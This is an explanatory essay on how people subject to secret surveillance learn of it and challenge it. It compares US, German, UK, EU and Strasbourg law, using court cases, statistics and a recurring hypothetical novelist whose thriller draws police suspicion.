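The US Wiretap Act of 1968 requires the judge to have notice served on the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days after the order and any extensions end. The notice, called an *inventory*, tells them that the order existed, when the judge issued it, what period it covered and whether investigators intercepted anything.

The recipient can then ask the judge for access to the recordings, the application and the order, and the judge decides how much to release. The recipient can also sue for damages, but investigators who relied on a court order in good faith have a complete defence. If the investigators honestly mistook the novelist for an attacker and got a valid order, she would probably learn what had happened but receive no money.

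The government can ask the judge to postpone the inventory for good cause. The target isn't present for this request because they don't yet know about the surveillance. The Act sets no maximum length for the postponement. US law starts from a firmer deadline than German law but has no equivalent of the German rules for the twelfth month and the fifth year.

### How postponement becomes routine

In the US, the Stored Communications Act covers stored messages, as opposed to the live conversations that wiretaps capture. It also governs when a provider may volunteer messages to the police. The Act doesn't require investigators to tell a customer when they use a warrant to get stored messages from a provider. They must notify the customer if they use a subpoena or certain court orders, but a court can repeatedly delay that notice for up to 90 days at a time.

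When investigators have a warrant, the customer can usually learn of it only from the provider. Most of the large AI companies promise to tell customers about government requests unless the law forbids it. Under the Act, a court can issue a gag order that forbids the provider to tell the customer if notice would endanger someone, lead a suspect to flee or destroy evidence, or otherwise seriously jeopardise an investigation. The court decides how long the order lasts.

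These are good reasons for secrecy in many investigations, but some courts have imposed it almost automatically and with no end date. In 2008 Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston, counted 3,886 electronic surveillance orders that his court had sealed "until further order" between 1995 and 2007. He found that 99.8% of them were still sealed, though many of the investigations must have ended long before. Most likely, nobody had a reason to reopen the files. The investigators had what they wanted, the judges had moved on to other cases, and the people under surveillance didn't know the orders existed.

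In 2016 Microsoft sued the US Department of Justice over orders that barred it from telling customers the government had sought their data. Microsoft said it had received 2,576 of these orders in 18 months and that 1,752 of them, or 68%, had no end date. The following year, the department told its prosecutors to seek orders of no more than a year in most cases, and Microsoft dropped the suit.

An end date on a gag order helps, but it only permits the provider to tell the customer. The Act doesn't require the provider to notify the customer once the order expires, so notice depends on whether the company tracks the date and keeps its promise. Under the German rules, by contrast, somebody has to decide whether to notify each person, even if the decision is to wait.

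### How many people are told

Germany publishes the outcomes of these decisions. The table uses the Deutscher Bundestag's figures for 2022. The first column covers interception of particular people's communications. The second covers requests to companies such as phone operators for customer data, and the use of IMSI catchers, devices that locate or identify mobile phones. The last covers strategic monitoring.

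| Decision about notice, 2022 | Interception of particular people | Customer data and IMSI catchers | Strategic monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the person | 187 (16%) | 88 (20%) | 4 |
| Postpone | 761 (66%) | 305 (68%) | 10 |
| Never tell | 67 (6%) | 30 (7%) | 0 |
| Impossible to tell | 143 (12%) | 25 (6%) | 2 |
| Total | 1,158 | 448 | 16 |

Postponement was by far the most common outcome, even though the surveillance of these people had already stopped. The Bundestag report mentions that a service may want to resume the surveillance or may still be investigating the person by other means, such as physical observation. These could be good reasons in each case, but they also mean that the state often remains interested in someone after a wiretap ends, and it usually doesn't notify them until that interest ends too.

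The 16% would be a misleading estimate of how many people ever find out, because the authorities will review the postponed cases. In the first column, 397 people's cases were settled in 2022, and the authorities decided to tell 187 of them, or 47%. If later decisions followed the same pattern, a little under half of all 1,158 people would eventually be told. This is only a rough guide, because the Commission can't choose permanent silence until five years have passed, so older cases will probably turn out differently from new ones.

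Very few people seem to sue. Three lawsuits over interceptions of particular people were pending during 2022, all about surveillance from earlier years. The courts dismissed one, and the other two remained open. There were no lawsuits over customer data requests or IMSI catchers. Dividing three by 187 wouldn't give a true rate, since people may sue long after the notice.

Most recipients may have accepted that the surveillance was justified, or may not have wanted to pay a lawyer and draw attention to an old suspicion. Notice could still help them get their records destroyed or understand why a border guard had questioned them. It also gives the services a reason to be careful, even if few people go to court, because they know a judge may later read the file.

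The Commission received nine complaints that year from people who believed that the services had violated their privacy. People can complain without having been notified, but only if they suspect surveillance. The small number fits the view of the European Court of Human Rights in *Klass* that this remedy would work only in exceptional cases.

The United States doesn't publish comparable figures. The annual statistics under the Wiretap Act cover orders, arrests, convictions and attempts to exclude evidence, but not how many inventories judges served or postponed. The US deadline looks stricter than the German rules, but outsiders can't check how often the authorities meet it.

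### Notices without reasons

Someone who is told about surveillance may still not know enough to respond. An American inventory would give the novelist the dates of the wiretap but not the reason for it. She might guess that it had to do with her taxes, her brother or a foreign friend, and never think of the stadium chapter. OpenAI's "cyber abuse" warnings have the same weakness.

A notice without details is much more useful to a person who was under surveillance if a court can review the case. She can ask the judge for the surveillance application without proving anything, and the judge can read the whole file before deciding what to show her. If no one could demand the file, she would have to argue against a suspicion she couldn't see.

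### People the authorities can't find

German authorities couldn't notify 143 of the people in the first column. Some had died, some had never been fully identified, and some phone lines were registered to people who didn't exist. The state might track down more of them, but it would have to collect further personal data about people it no longer has any reason to investigate. For someone whose voice appears once on a recording, that search could intrude more than the original interception did.

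AI providers face a similar obstacle with end users whom they know only by a hashed identifier.

### Bystanders

More than half of the 1,158 people were not suspects. The Deutscher Bundestag counts 592 as secondary targets, meaning they were thought to pass messages to or from a suspect or to have a phone that a suspect used. The authorities decided to tell 103 of them, or 17%, compared with 15% of main targets. They postponed notice for 331, often because the person probably still knew the suspect or others in the suspect's circle.

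The bystander's right to know therefore depends on someone else's conduct. A suspect's sister may have done nothing wrong, but the authorities can wait years to notify her because she might tell the suspect. The suspect's privacy is another reason not to notify her, since the notice can reveal who was under suspicion. The Thüringer Landesregierung's *Bericht der Landesregierung*, on police surveillance in the German state of Thuringia, lists nine cases in 2024 in which the police gave no notice because of the legitimate interests of third parties.

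Under US wiretap law, only the people named in the order or application are entitled to a notice of the wiretap, called an inventory. The judge decides whether anyone else whose conversations were intercepted should get one. In *United States v. Donovan* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the government must give judges the information they need to decide this. But it also held that the wiretap evidence could still be used if the government failed to do so, which made the rule easier to neglect.

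### Surveillance that doesn't end

All of these procedures begin when the monitoring stops, so an authority can delay notice by continuing to monitor. In Germany, each renewal needs a new application and the Commission's approval, which makes it harder to extend surveillance just to avoid telling someone. But a long investigation still delays notice to the person, whatever the motive for continuing it.

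Germany's foreign intelligence service began an operation against Islamist terrorism in 2018 and was still running it in 2022. Mainly because of this operation, the number of main targets rose from 464 in the first half of 2019 to 13,952 in the first half of 2022. It then fell to 8,322 in the second half. At least 5,630 people must have dropped out of the count, yet the authorities considered notice for only 566 main targets in all of 2022.

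The Bundestag report doesn't explain the gap. The authorities may have reviewed the others later, or may have been waiting for the whole operation to end. Many of these people may live abroad, where German officials would struggle to reach them. Thousands of people were apparently no longer under surveillance before anyone had decided whether to tell them. In the meantime, they could complain to the G 10 Commission if they had reason to think a German intelligence service had monitored them.

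## Challenging a secret system without proof of being a target

Someone who never gets a notice can still try to challenge the surveillance law itself. A legal challenge to a secret monitoring system by a person who cannot prove they were monitored is called an *abstract challenge*. Most courts are reluctant to hear one because they require *standing*, meaning that the person suing must have been harmed by what they are challenging, or be about to be harmed by it. The requirement stops people from suing over every policy they dislike and gives judges the facts of a real case.

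When surveillance is secret, the people it affects can't get the facts to prove they were targets. Roman Zakharov, a Russian editor, objected to a ministerial order that made phone companies install equipment giving the security services direct access to calls. According to the European Court of Human Rights, the Russian courts decided that he had no standing to challenge the order. They reasoned that the equipment didn't by itself interfere with his privacy. Only intercepting his calls would, and he couldn't prove that this had happened.

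### How a secret law can make someone a victim

An individual can bring a case to the European Court of Human Rights only as the "victim" of a violation. In *Klass*, the 1978 case about Germany's G 10 Act, the Court accepted the five applicants as victims even though they had no evidence that anyone had tapped their phones.

People can't challenge surveillance they don't know about, so a state could in effect remove the right to privacy by keeping its conduct secret. The judges found this unacceptable and concluded that people whom secret surveillance might affect must have some way to bring a case to court.

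The other reason was the harm caused by the threat of monitoring. The German authorities could monitor anybody's post and phone calls. The judges accepted that this "menace of surveillance" restricts free communication, and so interferes with the rights of everyone the law could reach, even if no official ever listens to them.

At the hearing, the German government said that it had never monitored the five applicants. The judges held that this made no difference to the applicants' status. Otherwise, a government could end any such case with a denial that nobody could check.

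The argument about access is weaker in a country where people can get a secret file reviewed, but the argument about harm still applies there. The argument about harm also allows almost everyone to bring a case, since almost everyone has a phone. The European Commission of Human Rights later held that *Klass* couldn't cover every person in the United Kingdom who feared the security services, and it required applicants who alleged actual surveillance to show a "reasonable likelihood" of it. But the Court continued to accept applicants who challenged a surveillance law in general, so much depended on how a lawyer phrased the complaint.

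The European Court of Human Rights' *Kennedy v. the United Kingdom* (2010) brought the two lines of cases closer together. Kennedy had campaigned against miscarriages of justice after a murder case in which he accused the police of impropriety. He complained that some calls never reached him and that others were hoaxes. The judges found that this didn't show a reasonable likelihood of interception, then considered what remedies he had in the UK and his risk of interception.

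Neither the murder case nor the campaign seemed to fall within the legal grounds for interception. But Kennedy alleged that somebody was monitoring him unlawfully to intimidate him, and the judges in *Kennedy* couldn't rule out that he was potentially at risk. This was enough for him to challenge the law, although they ultimately found no violation.

### The novelist in two countries

In *Zakharov* (2015), the Court turned the *Kennedy* approach into a general test. Under this test, the Court considers whether the law could apply to the applicant and whether the applicant has an effective domestic remedy.

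Suppose the novelist suspects that the police are listening to her calls about the stadium plot, but has no evidence. In the first country, the police can tap any phone and never tell anyone, and no independent body hears complaints. Because the law could reach anyone with a phone and there is no remedy at home, she or any other phone user can challenge it in Strasbourg without showing a particular risk of being tapped.

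In the second country, the police have the same powers, but anyone who suspects surveillance can complain to an independent tribunal that reads the secret files and can order redress. The novelist now has to show that her personal situation potentially puts her at risk of surveillance, but not that anyone has tapped her phone. She might manage this if she had interviewed former members of an armed group by phone for her research, but the neighbour would probably fail.

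The test gives states a reason to create proper remedies, because a state that has them can block claims from people like the neighbour. It also makes judges decide much of the case before they know whether they can hear it. In *Zakharov*, they accepted the applicant as a victim because Russia had no effective remedies, which was also one of the reasons they ruled against the law.

The UK falls on the stricter side of the test. A campaign there led to 663 complaints to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, according to the commentary *Human Rights Watch v Secretary of State*. The tribunal considered ten of them in *Human Rights Watch Inc & Ors v The Secretary of State* (2016) and decided that complainants in the UK had to show they were potentially at risk.

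### What judges read when there is no file

The judges in *Zakharov* looked at the surveillance rules and at evidence of how officials applied them, because in an abstract challenge there is no wiretap file to examine.

Russian law required a court order for each interception, but this safeguard was weaker in practice than it appeared. In notes that Zakharov submitted, district courts said that requests often came without supporting material and that judges never asked for any. They refused a request only for basic defects, such as a missing signature or an offence for which the law didn't allow interception. Some orders named no person or number and covered every phone call in the area where a crime had taken place.

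The security services could also listen without showing the phone company an order. The ministerial order barred the companies' equipment from logging interceptions, so an inspector looking for illegal wiretaps would have had no log to check. Prosecutors were supposed to supervise the system, but their offices also approved investigators' interception requests, and their inspection reports were secret.

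The European Court of Human Rights expected the Russian government to show with examples that prosecutors' supervision of surveillance worked. The government didn't submit a single inspection report or prosecutor's decision to stop a breach. Zakharov, the applicant, could hardly have obtained such documents himself, so an abstract challenge would be close to hopeless if applicants had to prove that the safeguards failed.

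The Court unanimously found a violation of Article 8. Zakharov had asked for 9,000 euros in damages, but the judges decided by 16 votes to one that the finding was sufficient redress. They awarded him 40,000 euros for his costs.

The judgment obliged Russia to bring its law into line with the Convention. Instead, Russia passed a law in 2016 requiring phone and internet companies to store the contents of people's communications for up to six months. The Council of Europe, to which the Court belongs, expelled Russia in 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine.

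### Three violations in Poland

In 2016, Poland gave its authorities wider surveillance powers as part of a set of anti-terrorism measures (Notes from Poland, *Polish surveillance law violates human rights, rules European court*, 2024). The chair of the Warsaw Bar and four people who worked with non-governmental organisations thought it highly likely that the authorities were monitoring them. They complained to the prime minister and the heads of the police and intelligence services. They were told that the services used the measures the law allowed and that their methods were confidential.

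The five then went to Strasbourg. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), a summary of the ruling, reports that the judges applied the *Zakharov* test and didn't require the applicants to show any personal risk. Polish law allowed the authorities to intercept the data of almost any phone or internet user, and people who suspected surveillance had no effective remedy. The text of the Anti-Terrorism Act covered only foreigners suspected of terrorism, but anyone who had been in contact with them could also be caught up in the surveillance.

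The judges examined three parts of the system and found a violation in each:

- **Wiretaps and similar measures.** Judges authorised these, but the law didn't require them to check for reasonable suspicion against the person. It also gave too little protection to lawyers' communications with clients.
- **Stored communications data.** Companies had to keep records on all their users for 12 months. The police and intelligence services could look at them at any time without going through the company.
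- **The Anti-Terrorism Act.** The head of the internal security agency could order surveillance for three months without independent approval. One of the officials supervising this was the Prosecutor General, who was also the minister of justice.

Polish courts approve up to 99% of wiretap requests, according to *Secret surveillance in Poland violates citizens’ privacy rights*, published by the digital rights network EDRi. EDRi blames a procedure that encourages judges to approve requests, though the rate could also be high because the police ask only when they have a strong case. Since the law didn't require judges to check for reasonable suspicion, their approval is weak evidence that the police had it.

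The ruling also indicated that when surveillance didn't lead to a prosecution, Poland should let people who were concerned that they had been targets seek review by a court and, separately, by an independent body. Privacy International, a campaign group, had intervened in the case. Its *Pietrzak and others v Poland* describes the judgment as a precedent for other European countries with similar systems.

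The applicants asked for no damages, and three of them received a total of about 3,150 euros for costs. None learned from the judgment whether the authorities had monitored them.

### Why the US Supreme Court refused

A challenge by a similar group failed in the United States. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, lets the government monitor foreigners abroad without showing a judge probable cause against each of them. A special court approves general procedures for choosing targets and protecting Americans' privacy. On the day the law took effect, a group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued, arguing that the government would probably intercept their calls and emails with people abroad, such as relatives of detainees at Guantánamo Bay.

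By five votes to four, the justices ruled in the US Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) that the group had no standing. The majority required the feared harm to be "certainly impending", and thought this one depended on five uncertain steps:

1. The government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. It would have to use Section 702 and not one of its other surveillance powers.
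3. The special court would have to approve the procedures.
4. The interception would have to succeed.
5. The plaintiffs would have to be part of the intercepted conversations.

The second step was also a problem because, even if interception was certain, the plaintiffs couldn't show that it would happen under the law they were challenging.

The plaintiffs also argued that they had already suffered harm, because they had to avoid some calls and instead travel to meet people in person. The majority replied that people can't create standing by spending money on a fear, or anyone could get into court "for the price of a plane ticket". It held that a change in behaviour caused only by fear of surveillance doesn't count as harm, whereas the European judges in *Klass* had treated the restriction on free communication as a harm in itself.

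The Strasbourg judges also saw the possibility that nobody could sue as a reason to relax the rule. The US majority did not think it was a reason to find standing, and added that others could challenge the law, including companies that received surveillance orders and defendants whom the government prosecuted with the resulting evidence. The government was supposed to notify those defendants, but the Justice Department had not been telling them when evidence derived from Section 702 surveillance. It gave the first such notice in October 2013, eight months after the ruling.

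Justice Stephen Breyer wrote for the four dissenters that there was a "very high likelihood" of interception. The plaintiffs held the kind of conversations that the new law covered, and the government had a strong motive to listen and the technology to do so. One of the lawyers said that, under the earlier law, the government had already intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving a client of his. UC Davis School of Law's *The First of Many Expected Five-Four Rulings at the Supreme Court* summarises the dissent's view that a high likelihood should be enough, because the future is never certain.

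The majority and the dissent disagreed partly because they were estimating different things. If each of the majority's five steps had a 90% chance of happening (all the numbers here are invented), the chance of all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%, well short of certain. But this is the chance of intercepting one particular conversation. If a lawyer had 500 such conversations and each had only a 1% chance of interception, the chance of at least one interception would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which isn't quite true, since a refusal by the special court would have protected all 500 conversations. Still, the plaintiffs needed only one interception, so the dissent's estimate seems closer to the right one.

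Companies soon saw a use for the ruling. Nine days later, Facebook (2013) filed a copy in a lawsuit over the company's tracking of internet users.

### State secrets

Even a plaintiff who satisfies *Clapper* may lose because of the *state secrets privilege*, which lets the US government keep evidence out of court if disclosing it would endanger national security. In 2015 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the National Security Agency over its searches of messages passing through the internet's main cables. Wikimedia argued that it had so much traffic, spread so widely, that the agency must be copying some of it.

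In 2021, a federal appeals court found that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to continue, but dismissed the case under the state secrets privilege, reasoning that the government couldn't defend itself without revealing how the programme worked. In 2022, the Supreme Court ruled in *FBI v. Fazaga* that the privilege survives even though the surveillance act lets judges review secret material in private. It declined to hear Wikimedia's case the following year.

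The *Clapper* majority objected to having courts privately check whether a plaintiff was a target, because a terrorist could then find out if he was under surveillance by filing a lawsuit and seeing whether the judge dismissed it. European abstract review avoids this problem because the judges never ask whether the applicant was a target, so their ruling can't reveal it.

### What changing the rules can fix

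The same feature limits how much an abstract challenge can help the person who brings it. If the novelist won, the state might have to introduce independent approval or stop storing everyone's records, which would protect people who had never heard of her case. But she still wouldn't know whether the police had tapped her phone. If they had, a file might still describe her as a possible attacker, because the judges wouldn't have asked whether the suspicion was correct.

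A user who lost her challenge would have even less. The judges in *Klass* and *Kennedy* heard the applicants' claims but ruled against them because they considered the safeguards adequate. Good safeguards reduce mistakes but don't eliminate them, and a ruling that the system is lawful doesn't correct those that remain.

Judges can also misjudge a system they see mainly on paper. In a separate opinion in *Zakharov*, Judge Dmitry Dedov pointed out that the Court had approved the German and British systems in *Klass* and *Kennedy*, and that both countries later had surveillance scandals. He thought an abstract review was more like an expert report than a judgment, and wanted the Court to focus on proven cases of surveillance. He expected people to find out about the surveillance "sooner or later".

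His first point has some support. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the Court found fundamental deficiencies in the UK's bulk interception of communications, including a lack of independent authorisation. *Kennedy* concerned a different part of the same British law. But waiting for people to find out would leave the least detectable surveillance unchallenged for longest. Dedov himself voted to find a violation.

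The quality of an abstract review also depends on how much the challenger can find out about the system. Zakharov could draw on published laws, court statistics and the district courts' notes. Someone challenging OpenAI's referrals to the police would start with less, since the company hasn't published the structured criteria its staff apply.

Abstract challenges are also slow. The first Polish application reached Strasbourg in September 2017, and the judgment came in May 2024. In that time, the authorities could have opened and closed many files on innocent people, and a new law would help those people only if it required a review of old files.

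## Bodies that check secret files on a person's behalf

An *oversight body* is an independent institution with access to secret files. It can open the novelist's file, which the judges in an abstract challenge never do, and order an agency to correct what it did wrong.

Suppose a woman suspects the police are listening to her calls. She complains to an oversight body and explains her suspicion, but doesn't have to prove it. The body asks the police for whatever they hold on her. It reads the file, perhaps questions officers in a session she can't attend, and decides whether the police had legal grounds for any monitoring. If they didn't, it can order them to stop listening and destroy the recordings. Unless she wins, its reply will usually *neither confirm nor deny* that anyone monitored her, so she gets the same wording whether the police tapped her phone lawfully or never tapped it.

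The police keep their secret while someone outside the police checks their work, but the novelist has to trust a check she can't see.

### A complaint to the UK tribunal

Britain's first body of this kind, the Interception of Communications Tribunal, never upheld a complaint, according to Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained*. It received 273 complaints between 1993 and 1997, according to a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1998), and told complainants only whether it had upheld their complaint. Parliament created the tribunal after the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1984 in favour of James Malone, an antiques dealer who had discovered by chance in 1977 that the police were tapping his phone.

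The Investigatory Powers Tribunal replaced it in 2000. Anyone who believes a public authority has unlawfully used covert methods against them can complain for free, but they can't complain about a private company. Singh (2025), in *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal*, a lecture he gave after seven years as its president, explained that complainants often need only set out what they know or believe has happened. The authorities must then give the tribunal the documents and information it requires.

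The tribunal doesn't always investigate on suspicion alone. After the campaign that produced 663 complaints, it asked for more evidence before it would investigate, as ITPro's *Tribunal will not automatically listen to unlawful spying claims* reported. Human rights claims also have a one-year time limit, according to Berry's *Investigatory Powers Tribunal Claims and Complaints* (2023). The tribunal can extend it where that would be fair, so someone who first hears of a wiretap five years later depends on the judges' discretion.

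The tribunal decides most cases on paper, but it can hold a public hearing on *assumed facts* if a complaint raises a difficult legal question. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Open and closed proceedings* describes this method. The judges suppose, without deciding, that the complainant's allegations are true, and ask whether the conduct would be lawful. The novelist's lawyer could argue in open court that a fictional plot does not entitle the police to tap a phone. The government's lawyer could answer without admitting that anyone had tapped the novelist's phone. The judges would then look at the real file in a closed session.

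If a complainant won, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal would normally give her its findings of fact, and it could also award compensation or order the authority to destroy the data. If she lost, she would probably receive a letter reporting "no determination" in her favour. According to the tribunal's *Possible complaint outcomes*, this means either that the authorities did nothing to her that the tribunal can examine, or that what they did was lawful.

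Suppose the authorities have monitored 50 of 1,000 complainants, five of them unlawfully (all invented numbers). Those five learn that they won. The other 995 all get the same letter, and 45 of them (4.5%) were targets. Before complaining, each person had a 5% chance of being a target. A spy who complains to find out whether MI5, the domestic security service, is watching him therefore learns almost nothing from that letter.

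An innocent target learns just as little from the letter. The tribunal applies the principles of judicial review, so it mainly asks whether officials acted lawfully, not whether their suspicion was right. If the police misread the stadium chapter but did so reasonably, the novelist could lose, and the misreading could stay in her file.

### How often complainants win

The tribunal received fewer than 100 complaints in 2001 and over 400 in 2023, according to Singh. In 2024 the number passed 800, but more than 400 of those arose from the Manchester Arena bombing. Complaints rarely succeed.

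| Period | Complainant won | "No determination" | Total cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 5% | 28.9% | About 200 a year |
| 2017 | 4% | 10% | 201 |
| 2018 | 1% | 22% | 207 |
| 2019 | 1% | 14% | 249 |
| 2020 | 0% | 18% | 211 |
| 2021 | 0% | 13% | 372 |

In 2021 the tribunal dismissed 70% of cases as frivolous or vexatious. The law doesn't require it to consider such complaints, so many of the people who made them probably never got a full search of the files. Some complaints must be baseless, but a person under well-run surveillance may have nothing to report except an odd noise on the line, and a complaint based on that can look much like paranoia.

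These percentages don't measure how much surveillance is lawful, for the same reason that Anthropic's appeal figures don't measure how many bans are correct. Most people under surveillance never complain, and the complaints that are made probably come mostly from people who were never targets.

Better evidence shows that the tribunal used to miss problems. The Register (2016) reported that the tribunal had not upheld a single complaint about the intelligence agencies' surveillance until complainants could rely on the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. In February 2015 it ruled that the British agencies' arrangements for getting data from two US surveillance programmes had been unlawful until December 2014, because the public had known too little about the safeguards. The tribunal could have demanded details of those arrangements all along, but it seems to have needed outsiders who knew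 what to ask about.

### Errors nobody complained about

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the agencies' use of surveillance, can help people who don't suspect they were watched. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, he must tell a person about a serious error that affected them if he thinks disclosure is in the public interest. He must also tell them about any right to go to the tribunal.

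The Act treats an error as "serious" only if it caused the person significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of their human rights isn't enough by itself. The commissioner must also ask for the views of the authority responsible for the error, and weigh the person's interest in knowing against risks such as damage to national security.

Suppose an analyst mistypes a phone number and spends a month reading the novelist's messages. Nobody arrests her or refuses her a visa. The analyst has invaded her privacy for no reason, but the commissioner could still decide that the error was not serious and not tell her about it. German officials told the European Court of Human Rights in *Klass* that they did notify people in cases like this.

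In 2023 the commissioner's inspectors investigated 11 potentially serious errors, and he decided to inform the people affected in two of the cases, according to his office IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*. One case concerned the seizure of migrants' phones and the other a wrongful arrest. In both, the people affected already knew that something had happened to them. A test based on harm tends to have this result because people usually notice serious harm, and it works worst for measures that people don't notice.

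### When a secret check can be better than notice

In *Big Brother Watch*, decided on 25 May 2021, the European Court of Human Rights considered bulk interception, in which an agency collects large flows of international communications and searches them. The court held that a remedy may protect people better if it doesn't depend on their being told that their communications were intercepted.

The Court reasoned that a duty to notify usually has an exception for national security, which can leave the duty with little practical effect. German authorities mostly postponed notice in 2022, which supports this. Notice is also difficult in bulk interception, because many targets live abroad and the agency may not know where. A tribunal that accepts complaints from people who only suspect they were watched can help those whom no notice would reach.

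If a surveillance system does not notify people, the European Court of Human Rights requires the body that reviews complaints to be independent of the government, though it need not be a court. Its procedure must be fair, with arguments from both sides as far as possible. It must give reasons for its decisions, and they must be binding, including on whether the agency has to stop intercepting communications or destroy material. The Court considered the UK tribunal a robust remedy, even though it found other parts of the British system unlawful. The tribunal rules it quoted include one that entitles successful complainants to a summary of the decision.

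In the other case, *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021), a Swedish foundation that represents people in rights cases challenged the country's signals intelligence system. Anyone could ask the Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate to check whether the signals intelligence agency had intercepted their communications and, if so, whether the interception was lawful. The Inspectorate could order the agency to destroy data, but it told the person only that it had carried out the check.

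The judges found a violation of Article 8, partly because members of the public could never get a reasoned decision in any form. They also objected that a complaint could require the Inspectorate to assess its own work, since it was the body that gave the agency access to the signals in the cables.

Lawyers and journalists can read and criticise the UK tribunal's published rulings, which they couldn't do with the Swedish Inspectorate's checks. But a losing complainant who gets "no determination" from the UK tribunal often receives no reasons, and knows hardly more about their own case than the Swedish complainant did.

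### Asking a data protection authority to look

EU law lets the police refuse to show a person their data if disclosure would, for example, obstruct an investigation. The person can then ask a data protection authority to check the data for them, which is known as *indirect access*.

In 2016 a Belgian man needed a security clearance to help set up an event in Brussels. The authorities refused it because he had taken part in ten demonstrations. He later asked Belgium's supervisory body for police data for access to the information about him. It replied only that it had carried out the necessary checks.

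The EU Court of Justice ruled in Case C-333/22, *Ligue des droits humains* (2023), that when an authority checks police files on a person's behalf, its reply to that person is a legally binding decision. By closing the case, the authority has decided whether the police handled the data lawfully and whether to use its powers to correct them. The person must therefore be able to challenge the reply in court, and the court must be able to examine the authority's reasons and evidence, including material the person can't see. The authority must also consider whether it can safely reveal more than the minimum, which is that it has made the checks and that the person may go to court.

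Under this ruling, a court can catch an authority that barely looked at the file, but the person still has to argue against a file they haven't read. The Belgian man at least knew about the ten demonstrations, because the refusal of his clearance had revealed them. Someone whose police file had never caused them any trouble wouldn't know what to dispute, or that there was a reason to ask.

### The US Data Protection Review Court

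The United States created its version to keep personal data flowing from Europe. EU law restricts transfers of personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately. In 2020 the EU Court of Justice struck down the arrangement that allowed transfers to the US, partly because Europeans had no effective remedy against American surveillance. In October 2022 President Biden ordered the creation of a new remedy, which the Department of Justice's *Data Protection Review Court* (2022) describes.

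If the novelist lived in France, she would complain through the French data protection authority. A civil liberties officer who works for the Director of National Intelligence would investigate first. The novelist or the intelligence agencies could then ask the review court to review the officer's decision, though nobody would tell her if the agencies did. Three judges would read the classified record and decide whether the officer had applied the law correctly and had "substantial evidence". Their ruling would bind the agencies.

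Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, she wouldn't have to show that anyone had collected her data or was about to. A terrorist couldn't discover surveillance by complaining, because the review court sends everyone the same reply, that it either found no violation or required "appropriate remediation".

| What happened to the complainant | UK tribunal's reply | Swedish reply in 2021 | US review court's reply |
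|---|---|---|---|
| No surveillance | No determination in their favour | The check is complete | No violation, or a violation put right |
| Lawful surveillance | The same | The same | The same |
| Unlawful surveillance | The complainant has won | The same | The same |

Complainants in the American system get the same letter whether they win or lose, so the letters would be identical if the judges ruled for every complainant or for none. Published totals could show how often complainants win without exposing any individual, but the rule lets the court decide whether to publish them. Biden's order does direct officials to check every five years whether information about a case has been declassified, and to tell the complainant if it may be available.

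Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the data arrangement, arguing among other things that the review court wasn't independent. The US Attorney General appoints the review court's judges for renewable four-year terms but can dismiss them only for limited reasons, such as misconduct or neglect of duty. In September 2025 the General Court found these safeguards sufficient. It noted that the Attorney General and the agencies may not hinder or unduly influence the review court's work, according to Agence Europe's *General Court dismisses action seeking annulment of transatlantic framework*.

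EU Law Analysis (2025) criticised the General Court for assessing American law as it stood in 2023, under the previous administration, although the higher EU court has looked at the situation at the time of the appeal. Latombe has appealed, partly on the ground that the review court isn't a tribunal "previously established by law" (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P*, 2025). He was still waiting for a ruling on 19 November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026). The Data Privacy Framework remains in force, with more than 3,700 participating organisations.

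In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The privacy group noyb argued that this brought down the whole arrangement, which relies on an independent commission to police companies. A European Commission official told the conference Duball covered that the ruling mainly concerns the commercial side, not government access to data. She may be right, but noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) also raises a separate problem with the review court, which sits inside the Justice Department and owes its independence to an executive order that a president can change at any time.

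### What makes the check reliable

The UK tribunal is harder to abolish or intimidate. It exists under an act of Parliament, and its members can be removed only if both Houses formally request it. The Home Office still pays for it, but in 2023 the Lord Chancellor took over recommending its members from the Home Secretary, whose department's decisions may come before the tribunal.

An independent body achieves little if it sees only what an agency chooses to find. In a 2025 Investigatory Powers Tribunal case, MI5 conceded a claim about communications data. It had searched for the original data itself and found none, and believed it had deleted it. It still held references to the data and extracts from it, which it promised to destroy. The tribunal can test such answers. When one police force reported that it held no relevant information, the tribunal asked the commissioner for help, and his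 inspectors visited the force's offices, interviewed staff and checked its records. Singh thinks the possibility of an unannounced inspection keeps every authority more honest. But in 2025 MI5 still had to apologise for giving false evidence to several courts, including this tribunal, about whether it had stuck to its policy of neither confirming nor denying in the case of one of its agents.

Published reasons let outsiders see whether the body ever rules against the agencies. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2023) published a judgment about MI5's long failure to follow the legal safeguards for personal data. The tribunal can sometimes also reveal what happened to an individual. In *Belhadj and Security Service*, Burton rejected the idea that a case about actual surveillance should end with a hypothetical answer. The tribunal then found that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had unlawfully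 held confidential legal material belonging to one of the claimants. Judges can therefore depart from the policy of neither confirming nor denying, at least when the complainant wins.

These bodies also need someone to argue against the agency. Burton, then the tribunal's president, pointed out in another case that the claimants' lawyers had raised matters a parliamentary committee had missed or failed to address. The claimants' lawyers have to leave during closed sessions, but Counsel to the Tribunal can then cross-examine witnesses and make the arguments the complainant would have made. The US court always appoints a *special advocate*, a security-cleared lawyer who reads the secret record and argues for the complainant's interests. IAPP's *Horvath, Rosenzweig to serve as Data Protection Review Court special advocates* (2024) reported the appointment of two, one a former chief privacy officer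 at Apple.

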